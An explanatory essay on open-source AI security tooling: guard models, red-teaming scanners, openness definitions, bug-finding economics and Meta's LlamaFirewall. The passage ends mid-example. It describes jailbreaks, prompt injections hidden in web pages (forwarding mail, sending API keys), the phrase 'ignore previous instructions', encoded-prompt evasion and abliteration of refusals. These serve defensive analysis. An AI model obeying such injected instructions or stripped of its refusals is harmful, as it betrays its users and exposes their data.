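# Open-Source AI Security Tooling and Its Effect on the Safety of AI Systems

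## What an AI security framework contains and what it means to release one openly

AI security tooling is software that protects an AI system from attack or checks it for weaknesses. An AI security framework is a collection of these programs, along with their models, rules and tests. Companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and IBM publish frameworks, or parts of them, for anyone to download. Most of the systems these frameworks protect are built on large language models, which produce text in reply to a prompt. Many are agents, in which a layer of software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions.

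The argument for publishing comes from ordinary software. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), anyone can inspect open source code, find flaws in it and fix them, and transparency has "repeatedly proven more secure than obscurity". GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) applies this argument to the software around a model. GitLab, which sells tools to programmers, has published the source code of the gateway that serves its AI features, along with the configurations of its agents. Both organisations are advocates, since they belong to an industry alliance that promotes open tooling, but the Linux Foundation acknowledges that openness alone does not guarantee trust.

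### Four jobs

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack that come up constantly in this field. A jailbreak is an input from a user that is meant to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, the user might ask a forbidden question as part of a role-play about a character who has no rules. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content the model reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. A web page might contain an instruction, invisible to human readers, for an assistant to forward the user's mail. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the user.

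The first job of the tooling is to guard a running system. A guardrail is a check that runs beside a model and blocks or flags its inputs, outputs or actions. The check is often a trained model, called a guard model. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, classifies a message as safe or unsafe, and the application's own code then passes the message on or stops it. Meta's later LlamaFirewall combines guardrails into a framework.

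Other tools support what security engineers call red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to test it before anyone relies on it. Nvidia's garak automates part of this work with probes, which are packaged attacks that a tester can run repeatedly against any model. Agent Security Index's *Best AI Red Teaming Tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison page based on project documents, not laboratory tests, describes garak as a scanner for jailbreaks, injection and leakage. Nvidia's Model Risk Bench adds training methods to such tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) dates it to 1 December 2026.

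A third job is to scan files and components, which checks the software an AI system depends on more than the system's behaviour. Tencent's A.I.G looks for publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in the servers that connect agents to tools, the add-on skills that agents load and the infrastructure beneath them.

The last job is to record what goes wrong. The clearest example is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, a proposal on which the Open Secure AI Alliance has asked for comments in *AI security has to be built in the open*. The exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, warn the affected parties and turn recurring failures into shared controls.

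### The parts of a release

A full release may contain eight parts. Publishers often leave some out, and each omission closes off a particular check.

| Part | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider cannot check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Trace which inputs reach which check and what follows a verdict | Whether some route into the system bypasses the checks |
| Guard-model weights | Run the guard privately, attack it without limit, retrain it | How the guard behaves beyond the trials that a hosted service permits |
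| Training data | Look for missing languages or attack types, and for test prompts that slipped into training | Whether a high score reflects skill or memory |
| Attack sets | Repeat the publisher's tests and judge how realistic they are | What a reported score covers |
| Detection rules | Read exactly which patterns raise an alarm | Where the rules have gaps, except by trial and error |
| Test results | Compare the publisher's figures with fresh measurements | Whether the publisher measured false alarms at all |
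| Licence | Know what changes and copies the publisher permits | Whether a repaired copy may lawfully circulate |
| Process for accepting changes | Send in a fault or a repair and follow its progress | Whether a report reached anyone able to act on it |

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of AI models in general and defines three classes of openness according to which components are released. The lowest, Class III, requires the model's architecture, its final parameters and descriptive documents such as evaluation results. With these, others can study, change and redistribute the model, but they can't confirm its producer's claims about it. Class II adds the evaluation data and the code for training, running and evaluating the model, so that outsiders can test those claims and debug the model. Class I adds the training datasets, the code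 that prepared them and snapshots of the model taken during training. A release doesn't qualify for a class if any component that class requires is under a restrictive licence. The difference between Class III and Class II matters a good deal for a guard model, because a Class III release may include an evaluation score without the test that produced it.

Audrey Tang, who worked on setting up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, observes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that even when test tools are published, no outsider can confirm that an inspector tested the same system the public uses, or that the published transcript is complete. Tang compares this with operating systems whose components each have a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Downloadable weights ease the first problem, since a user can compute the file's hash and compare it with that of the file the tester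 examined, but the transcript may still be incomplete.

A release may also cover only a small part of the system that needs protection. The Open Secure AI Alliance divides an agent into seven layers. These include enforcement, which allows or blocks an action at the affected system, and recovery, which removes access and rolls back changes. A published text classifier provides neither layer, so whoever builds the agent has to add them.

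### Open source and open weights

Software is open source when its licence lets anyone read, use, change and redistribute the source code. A model has open weights when anyone can download and run its trained parameters, whether or not its training code and data are public. Companies and journalists often do not distinguish between the two terms.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard list of open-source licences, has published a definition of open source AI. It requires that a system come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share it, and with whatever a person needs to modify it properly. For a trained model, that means the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Releasing the weights alone does not meet the definition. According to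 the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers tested existing models against the definition and found that Pythia, OLMo and T5 met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not.

The main disagreement was over training data. The definition allows developers to provide a detailed description of data they cannot legally share, such as medical records. Critics argue that anything less than full access weakens reproducibility, transparency and security. The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring full access would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. White and colleagues reserve their top class for models whose datasets are public. The critics have a point about guard models, because a guard model's training examples show most directly which attacks its developers had in mind.

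Licences are a separate source of confusion. White and colleagues use the term "source-available" for a release whose code everyone can read but whose publisher restricts its use. They also cite a count in which 64.67% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository, had no licence.

### Reading code and running a guard model

A filter might block every message that contains the words "ignore previous instructions". A programmer who reads that rule can see within seconds that a paraphrase, a translation or an encoded copy will pass.

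A guard model's behaviour comes from parameters, often billions of them, whose values emerged from training, rather than from lines of code that someone can read. The Open Source Initiative contrasts large language models, which often behave in ways that nobody can predict or explain, with the Linux kernel, which people wrote, developers can read and anyone can rebuild from source. An outsider who has the weights can run the guard as often as necessary but can't read them to find out what it will miss.

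*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on harmful and harmless prompts. Most of the prompts came from published collections, but 145 were new, many of them harmful requests disguised as office business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score and classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly, but only 33.8% of the new ones. Accuracy fell least for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

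The new prompts reflect one researcher's idea of what would work, and the results on them have a margin of error of about 8 points. The paper reports a total of 1,445 prompts, but the five sources it lists add up to 1,545. Young also cannot tell whether the models were trained on the published prompts or only learned their style, which open training data would help to settle. Still, a drop of 57 points is far outside the margin of error, and someone found it only by testing the model on prompts that its makers had not published or collected.

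An Nvidia guard model and an IBM one answered harmful requests instead of classifying them in 13.6% and 11.1% of responses, respectively. Google's ShieldGemma-2B scored from 48.6% to 69.3% on the same prompts, depending on the template that wrapped them. So when a publisher releases a guard model's weights without the surrounding code, much of the model's performance depends on code that users must supply themselves.

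Young withheld the detailed attack templates to keep them from attackers. This is reasonable, but it also prevents other researchers from rerunning the test behind the 33.8% figure. Everyone who publishes attack sets or detection rules faces the same trade-off, because the material that lets defenders check a tool also helps attackers design adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the defence they target.

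### Why a framework accompanies a model

A company that hosts a model on its own servers can filter every request and reply, watch for abuse and change the filters quickly. A file of weights includes none of these checks, so whoever downloads it and builds a product on it must supply them. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation assigns this responsibility to the business that deploys the system, whichever kind of model it uses. Publishing a guardrail framework with the weights gives that business ready-made checks to install.

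The same business can also leave the framework out, because nothing in the download requires it. Even the refusals that a developer trains into the weights can be removed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes abliteration, a procedure that finds and cancels the patterns by which a model identifies harmful requests. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, scored Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 on its safety benchmark before abliteration and at about 3 afterwards. Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what someone asks for, not whether that person could carry out an attack. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the non-profit found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups use such models.

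So a published guardrail can protect a willing operator against hostile users and poisoned content, but it does nothing against a hostile operator. Developers have to deal with that risk before they release weights, because they cannot recall them afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company fine-tuned its Inkling models before release to bring out their worst capabilities. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. That was its own judgement, though four outside organisations also tested Inkling.

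### The inspection chain

Publishing a security tool makes its users safer only if someone inspects it, finds a fault and reports it, a maintainer fixes the fault, and users deploy the fix. For example, a guard model might overlook harmful requests in Base64, a common way of encoding text. The weakness is realistic, since *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 18 guard models, found them vulnerable to encoded prompts. An outsider has to run the guard, think of trying encoded text, notice that the requests pass, and tell the maintainers, who need a channel for such reports and the time to answer them. Once the maintainers release a repaired version, every operator has to install it.

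The fourth step differs between code and models. A maintainer can add a few lines that decode Base64 before the guard runs, and other programmers can review them. If the guard model itself misclassifies inputs, the maintainer has to collect examples, retrain the model, check that it hasn't become worse at something else and publish the new weights. To do this independently, an outsider needs what the Open Source Initiative lists for repairing an AI system: the software that prepared the data, the software that trained the model, the parameters and all the data that the developer may legally share. With only the weights, an outsider can fine-tune the guard or put a filter in front of it, but can't repeat the original training with the missing examples added.

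### Six measures

People cite adoption, the number of faults found, the time to fix them, attack success rate, false positive rate and real incidents as evidence that a tool works, but these measures bear on different steps of the chain. The number of faults found shows that somebody is looking for them, though a high count may mean either diligent inspectors or poor software. Time to fix is usually measured only up to the maintainer's release of the fix, and users may take much longer to install it.

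Attack success rate and false positive rate describe the tool itself:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{attacks that achieve their goal}}{\text{attacks attempted}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

Either figure is misleading without the other. A guard that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, which is why *DecipherGuard* (2025) criticises evaluations that report only results on attacks. Conversely, a community-built version of Llama Guard in Young's test blocked 0.4% of the harmless prompts but let through 88.1% of the harmful ones. Small error rates also add up over many requests. At a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day wrongly blocks 10,000 of them. If a guard misses one attack in ten and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries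 20 times has a probability of $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of getting past it at least once.

Both rates depend on the test set as well as the tool. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, and its detection rate ranged from 49% to 100% depending on the attack. ShieldGemma looked lax in Young's test, where the larger version caught 32.2% of harmful prompts and allowed 95.9% of harmless ones. *TRACE* found the reverse, with the ShieldGemma models wrongly blocking safe content at a much higher rate than they missed unsafe content.

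Adoption is the easiest thing to measure, but it is the measure furthest from the outcome that matters. According to the Agent Security Index, on 9 November 2026 the testing tool Promptfoo had about 27,000 stars on GitHub, the site where its developers publish the code, and garak had about 10,000. A star is a bookmark that a user adds with one click. Downloads are a closer measure of use, but an operator may download a guardrail and never switch it on, set it to log attacks without blocking them, or run a version with a known fault. A tool can also create new risks. A.I.G, with about 7,400 stars, has a web platform without authentication, so an operator who puts it on the public internet gives attackers a new way in.

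A fall in incidents among organisations that adopt a security tool would not prove that the tool caused it, because those organisations probably take other precautions as well. To show that it did, an investigator would need comparable organisations without the tool and a count of incidents that does not depend on voluntary reporting.

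## What ordinary open-source software shows about public inspection

The case for publishing AI security tools rests on two older arguments, one about ciphers and the other about software.

In an 1883 essay on military cryptography, Auguste Kerckhoffs advised designers of ciphers to assume that the enemy already knows the method, so that only the key has to stay secret. Everyone who uses a cipher must know its method, but they can change the key whenever they like. Cryptographers still follow this principle. It means that designers shouldn't rely on keeping the method secret, not that publishing a design improves it. The principle also suits ciphers better than programs. An army can replace a leaked key, but a program with a flaw stays open to attack until someone rewrites the code and users install the new version.

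The argument about software comes from *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay by the programmer Eric Raymond on how volunteers built the Linux operating system. Its best-known line is "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond's longer version, which Meneely quotes in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, is that with a large enough base of testers and co-developers, someone will soon pin down almost every problem and someone will find the fix obvious. Raymond named this Linus's law, after the creator of Linux. His critics attacked the condition that the base be large enough. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) cites a sceptic named Levy, who replied, "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?"

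Opponents of open source had a further objection, which was that attackers can read the code too.

### Anderson's model

In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Ross Anderson asked whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. To answer this, he used a model from reliability engineering in which people test a program at random and remove each bug they find.

Each bug $i$ has a rate $E_i$, the chance that one test triggers it. The chance that the bug is still undetected after $t$ tests is $e^{-E_i t}$. Adding up the rates of the bugs that remain gives the chance that the next test causes a security failure:

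$$E(t) = \sum_i E_i\,e^{-E_i t} \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

$K$ is lower when the code starts out better. An attacker's search is further testing, so the attacker should expect to need about $t/K$ tests to find a way in.

If a program had a single bug, the risk would fall exponentially with testing. A large program has bugs of every degree of rarity, though, and testers clear out the common ones first. After a long period of testing, Anderson shows, the number of bugs with a rate near $\varepsilon$ is roughly proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. There are then about as many bugs that take between 1,000 and 10,000 hours to find as bugs that take between 100 and 1,000. Putting this distribution into the sum gives

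$$\int_0^\infty \varepsilon \cdot \frac{K}{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon t}\, d\varepsilon = \frac{K}{t}$$

so twice as much testing only halves the failure rate.

Now suppose that the publisher withholds the source code, and that this makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find, for defenders and attackers alike. Each rate $E_i$ becomes $E_i/\lambda$, and

$$\sum_i \frac{E_i}{\lambda}\, e^{-E_i t/\lambda} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

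The two factors of $\lambda$ cancel. With $K = 1$ and tests measured in hours, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a bug in an open program that defenders have tested for 10,000 hours. If the same program is closed and $\lambda$ is 5, the defenders' 10,000 hours achieve only as much as 2,000 hours with the source, so more bugs remain. But the attacker also works at a fifth of the speed, so finding a bug still takes about 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 hours.

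Anderson's 2005 restatement, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists the assumptions: there must be enough bugs for statistics to apply, they must be independent and identically distributed, people must discover them at random, and someone must fix each one as soon as it is found. He compared the result to a theorem in economics that every well-behaved auction raises the same revenue under ideal conditions. Governments that sold mobile-phone spectrum under slightly different rules earned wildly different sums because the conditions were not ideal. The theorem was useful because it helped them see which conditions to look at, and Anderson meant his own to be used in the same way.

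Most commercial software departs from the ideal because the company's own testers have the source and attackers don't. If insiders test for $t_a$ hours with the source and outsiders for $t_b$ hours without it, the attacker's expected search is $(\lambda t_a + t_b)/K$ hours, compared with $(t_a + t_b)/K$ if everybody has the source. Anderson argued that this advantage soon disappears, because a popular product has tens of thousands of outside testers. With 10,000 inside hours, a million outside hours and $\lambda = 5$, closing the code lengthens the attacker's expected search by only about 4%. His argument is weaker for a small project. If outsiders contribute only 10,000 hours, the expected search is $60{,}000/K$ hours for the closed program and $20{,}000/K$ for the open one, unless openness attracts more testers. Many AI security tools are young and specialised, so they may be closer to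 the small project than to a popular product like Windows.

### Breaking the symmetry

The formula is easy to extend to cases in which openness helps one side more. Let opening the code make defenders $d$ times as productive and attackers $a$ times as fast. The attacker's expected search then becomes

$$\frac{d}{a}\cdot\frac{t}{K}$$

With $K = 1$ and 10,000 hours of testing as before, the result depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $a$. The values below are illustrative, not measured.

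| Effect of opening the code | $d$ | $a$ | Attacker's expected search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides work five times as fast | 5 | 5 | 10,000 hours |
| Defenders gain more, because attackers could already take the compiled program apart | 5 | 2 | 25,000 hours |
| Attackers read the code and no defender does | 1 | 5 | 2,000 hours |

The figures in the bottom row illustrate Levy's objection. Anderson made the same point about volunteers, who mostly fix the failures that irritate them. He doubted that they would give the smartcard drivers in Linux as much attention as a hostile government might. He wrote that the security of a component depends on "the amount of scrutiny that it actually gets".

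Fast repair can make an open program safer than a closed one, even if openness helps attackers find bugs faster. Anderson recalls one vendor that had a grace period to fix a flaw before publication and spent it arguing about which department was to blame. His earlier paper gives the period as nine months, or about 39 weeks. Suppose that attackers spend 100 hours a week on a closed program and need 1,000 hours on average to find a particular bug. Over 39 weeks, they would find it with a probability of $1 - e^{-3.9}$, or 98%. If an open project lets them search five times as fast but repairs the bug within a week, the probability is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%.

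If defenders know of a bug that takes ten hours to find but don't fix it, an attacker needs slightly less than ten hours to find a bug, even if the rest of the program has been tested for many thousands of hours.

Rare bugs favour attackers whether the code is open or closed. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one of them, and can find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours removes about a thousand bugs, and has only a 0.1% chance of having removed the one that the attacker finds. Anderson reports that the security engineer Eric Rescorla concluded from this line of thought that if bugs are independent, fixing one hardly makes a program harder to attack, while announcing it makes every unpatched copy trivial to attack.

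Other departures from the model's assumptions favor open software. Programmers may write more carefully when they expect others to read their work, which lowers $K$, and users of open software may be more willing to report faults. Secrecy can also leave a system brittle. The processors that banks use to protect cash card PINs had been around for some 20 years, but few people outside the payments industry had examined them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The model also assumes that maintainers are honest, which is unsafe, since a trusted contributor planted a backdoor in the XZ compression library.

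### Comparing open and closed programs

Schryen compared eight open-source and nine closed-source packages that did similar jobs, such as Firefox and Internet Explorer, or Apache and Microsoft's web server. He took their published vulnerabilities from the US government's National Vulnerability Database as it stood in January 2009 and searched vendors' sites and security databases by hand for patches.

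The median severity of a published vulnerability, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.7 for the open packages and 6.8 for the closed ones. In the median open package, 30.28% of vulnerabilities were highly severe, compared with 45.95% in the median closed one. The median share of vulnerabilities still unpatched was 17.6% for open packages and 30.4% for closed ones. All three differences favour open source, but neither difference in severity was statistically significant ($p = 0.11$ and $p = 0.06$), and Schryen reports no significance test for the unpatched shares. He concluded that open and closed software do not differ significantly. But with only 17 packages, such tests could easily miss a moderate real difference, so his result is consistent with Anderson's model but does not confirm it.

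The differences between vendors, and between the products of a single vendor, were much larger. Microsoft had left 4% of the published vulnerabilities in Office 2003 unpatched and 66% of those in Internet Explorer 7. It also patched the severe ones first. The worst of the open packages, Apache, had 26% unpatched. Schryen attributed the pattern more to each vendor's policy than to whether it published its code. He did not compare how quickly vendors issued patches, one of the quantities that matter most in the model, because the database's publication dates were unreliable.

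In 12 of the 17 packages, vulnerabilities kept appearing at a steady rate for years, so neither open nor closed projects were running out of flaws. Schryen also cites a study of OpenBSD, an open operating system with a reputation for careful review. The flaws that had been in its code from the start had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years. Ideally, researchers would compare the open and closed versions of a program that had split in two, as Anderson suggested, because both would start with the same bugs.

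Another group of studies asked whether more people means fewer flaws. Meneely and Williams (2009) weighed Raymond's view against the worry about "too many cooks in the kitchen". They used the change history of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to identify who had worked on each file and with whom, then compared this with the kernel's known vulnerabilities. *Strengthening the empirical analysis of the relationship between Linus' Law* (2010) repeated the analysis with 18 more months of kernel vulnerabilities and added the programming language PHP and the network analyser Wireshark. Meneely reported that, across the three projects, files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have at least one vulnerability after release. Only 3% to 6% of files had such vulnerabilities.

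These studies do not refute Raymond. His claim also covers people who only read or test code, while the change history records only those who edited it. Files that many developers edit are probably longer, more complicated and more important than others, so they would have more flaws whoever edited them. They may also attract more inspectors, who would find more of their flaws. However, the studies do undermine the use of a project's number of contributors as a sign of its security.

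### Heartbleed and the move to machine inspection

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the open-source library that encrypted traffic for a large part of the web. OpenSSL let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message, which the other computer sent back. The sender also stated the message's length, and the faulty code never checked the stated length against the real one. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was stored next to the message in the server's memory, including passwords and private keys.

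The error had been in released versions of OpenSSL for about two years. The code was public and used worldwide, and a competent programmer could have spotted the error by reading a few lines, but only one person worked on OpenSSL full time. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said of that year's major open-source flaws that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". He argued for money and staff rather than more faith in volunteers.

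OpenSSL had an enormous number of users, so Heartbleed shows that wide use does little to ensure inspection. A company that installs a library because everyone else has installed it adds nothing to $t$ in Anderson's formula. It may even assume that others have checked the code, an assumption that is just as tempting with a popular guardrail.

Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed. It uses fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Maintainers write a small piece of code that connects their project to the fuzzer, and Google runs it continuously on its own servers. The system privately reports each crash to the maintainers and later checks whether their fix works. By Google's count, OSS-Fuzz had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs in about 1,000 projects by May 2025. The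 Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says new help for maintainers should build on long-standing efforts, including OSS-Fuzz.

OSS-Fuzz is probably the best evidence that public code can lead to large numbers of repairs. It depends on openness, which lets Google build and test a thousand projects without negotiating for access to each. But a company's servers do the inspecting, rather than people who happen to read the code, and the maintainers had agreed to take part. Nobody knows how many of the bugs would have been found anyway. Fuzzing is also best at finding faults that make a program crash, so it would not detect a content filter that approves a harmful request without crashing.

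### The repair backlog of 2026

Language models have since made flaws much easier to find. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic uses its Claude models to search widely used software for vulnerabilities. Its best model for this at the start was Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shared the first results with an open-source security mailing list on 23 May 2026. As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects and knew of 97 patches.

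Anthropic (2026) gives a later count that extends to 2 November. The May figure below for vulnerability candidates comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
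| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched reports doubled, but the number without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those 164 days, reports increased by about 21 a day and patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

The gap is too large to be explained only by the many recent reports, which maintainers have had little time to patch. Even if all 629 patches had fixed vulnerabilities that Anthropic reported by May, about three in five of the vulnerabilities reported by then would still have been open more than five months later.

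Some of the reports may not need a patch. Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the candidates and judged 94.2% valid, but Anthropic's count of valid candidates includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without any such check, sometimes at their request, and these may include false alarms. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also found that many reported findings duplicated its other findings and stopped counting them, which made the November total lower than October's. The growth rates above are therefore approximate.

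Anthropic says the bottleneck is now the human capacity to sort reports, pass them on, and write and distribute patches. Maintainers' experience supports this claim, although the company has an interest in presenting its model as very good at finding bugs. In June 2026, the Atlantic Council noted that the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on a vast number of devices, had said the rate of security reports had doubled in a year. That March, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had given $12.5 million to help maintainers handle the influx of reports.

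The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) questioned the figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. The Atlantic Council found that 27 of 1,611 entries had published details. Anthropic keeps details private to give maintainers time to fix the flaws, but it first publishes a hash of each finding. Once the details come out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic has not altered them. Until then, an outsider cannot tell whether an entry is a serious flaw, a trivial one or a mistake.

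A patch protects only those who install it, but Anthropic counts a patch as soon as the maintainers release it. Attackers can also use the patch to see where the flaw was. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox, which is open source, and the Windows kernel, which is not, into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each by Anthropic's estimate. If models can analyze compiled programs almost as easily as source code, then $\lambda$ is shrinking towards 1, and how fast the owners can repair the code matters more than whether it is public. This inference rests on only a few examples. Anthropic's count covers only open-source projects, and no comparable count exists for closed ones.

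### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders had to study the threat, and that secrecy doesn't work. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) replied in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that these arguments are sound for software flaws only because a patch is often easy to write, takes a matter of weeks, removes the flaw completely and reaches users through automatic updates.

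Without such a remedy, publication may mostly help attackers. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe expected the misuse of AI to resemble this case, because such misuse often exploits social habits. For example, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They relied on examples and reasoning, and did not count attacks or repairs.

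The argument concerns research that people could misuse, but a guardrail is a defence. Anyone applying the argument to AI security tools therefore has to ask, for each kind of fault, whether a repair exists and how it reaches users.

Much of an AI security tool is ordinary code. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) mentions a vulnerability in TensorFlow, a library for building AI models, that is listed in the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Maintainers can patch a flaw like this in the usual way, and the lessons from ordinary open-source software apply to it in full, including the one about overworked maintainers.

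A guard model that misjudges its inputs is a harder case. Bieringer and colleagues point out that known attacks on AI models are mostly independent of the particular model. Doctored inputs, for instance, may fool any model that accepts inputs. In Anderson's terms, the bugs are correlated, so one discovery can be useful against many products, while each developer has to retrain separately. Reporting is also harder, because the standard catalogue relies on others being able to examine the software. Companies often keep their models and data confidential, and then nobody else can reproduce the fault. Bieringer and colleagues' position paper does not measure how long such faults last. In Young's experiment, however, the best guard did far worse on new prompts than on published ones, which suggests that training against known attacks gives limited protection against new ones.

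Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment by the team behind Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles. The team ran Grover's output through a detector for such articles and kept only what it missed. The remaining articles were harder to detect, but the detector recovered if it could train on many of these new examples. An attacker who downloads a guard model can do the same filtering in private, as often as necessary. The defenders can retrain the guard, but they first need examples of what got through, and the attacker has no reason to supply them. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this as one reason not to make a detector freely available.

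There are two reasons not to extend their pessimism to all shared tooling. First, their comparison between AI and software assumed that software is patched quickly, and Anthropic's figures for 2026 no longer fit that assumption. Second, they argued that publication does little for defenders like Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and would probably make the same discovery themselves, but most businesses that build on a language model have no such staff. A free guardrail with known gaps may be the only one these businesses can get, and its benefit to them has to be weighed against the help it gives attackers.

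How a repair reaches users depends more on who runs the tool than on whether the fault is in code or in a model. A company that hosts its own guard can replace it for every customer at once, while operators who downloaded a guard and never update it keep running a filter whose weaknesses are public.

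## Meta's LlamaFirewall: a guardrail framework released for Llama models

Meta distributes its guardrails as downloads, so it depends on operators to install fixes. It has released such tools since December 2023, when it started Purple Llama, an umbrella project for safety software to accompany Llama models. Security teams call attackers red and defenders blue, and Meta chose purple because the project was meant to do both jobs. In the launch statement, which appears in OECD's *Purple Llama*, the company argued that developers could not deal with AI's risks in isolation and said it wanted to "level the playing field".

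The first release had three parts: a 27-page guide to responsible use, the guard model Llama Guard, and CyberSec Eval, a set of tests for the security risks of language models. Simon Willison, the programmer who had named prompt injection the year before, found the release disappointing. In *Announcing Purple Llama*, he pointed out that the material mentioned prompt injection only once and confused it with attempts to get around content restrictions. In 2024 Meta added Prompt Guard, a small classifier for jailbreaks and injections, and CodeShield, which checks code that models write.

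The largest release came on 29 April 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Releases Llama AI Open Source Protection Tools*, it included Llama Guard 4, which classifies images as well as text, two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, and the LlamaFirewall framework. Meta also updated CyberSec Eval and started a programme that gave selected partners further tools, some of them closed. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the framework works and how well it did in Meta's tests. Meta uses the framework in its own production systems.

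### What Meta published

Meta licenses its code and its models differently. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, has a copy of Purple Llama's licence table from early 2025, shortly before the release. It lists Meta's evaluations and CodeShield under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change and redistribute them, and each guard model under one of Meta's own Llama Community Licences. If Meta kept to this practice, LlamaFirewall's code is under the MIT licence, and Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 are under a Llama licence. SourceForge's *Purple Llama*, a page for a mirror of the repository, also gives the licence as MIT.

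The Llama licences allow commercial use, but according to Mozilla.ai's guide to *Llama Guard*, the Llama Guard models are gated, so users must obtain access before downloading the weights. *OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025), a paper on a rival product, classes LlamaFirewall as partly open source and Prompt Guard 2 as not open source.

Meta supplied most of the eight parts that a full release may contain. Outsiders can read the code and the detection rules, run the guard models, and study the complete prompt behind one of the guardrails. Meta also published 600 test scenarios. However, Chennabasappa and colleagues describe Prompt Guard 2's training data only by type, and they used a private benchmark to measure how well the model detects jailbreaks. Although outsiders can attack the model freely, they therefore cannot repeat the test that produced its best score.

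### One request through the three guardrails

Chennabasappa and colleagues give "Add support for filtering users by email domain" as an example of a request a developer might make to a coding agent. Suppose the agent searches the web for sample code and opens a page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the project's API keys, which work like passwords for other services, to an outside address.

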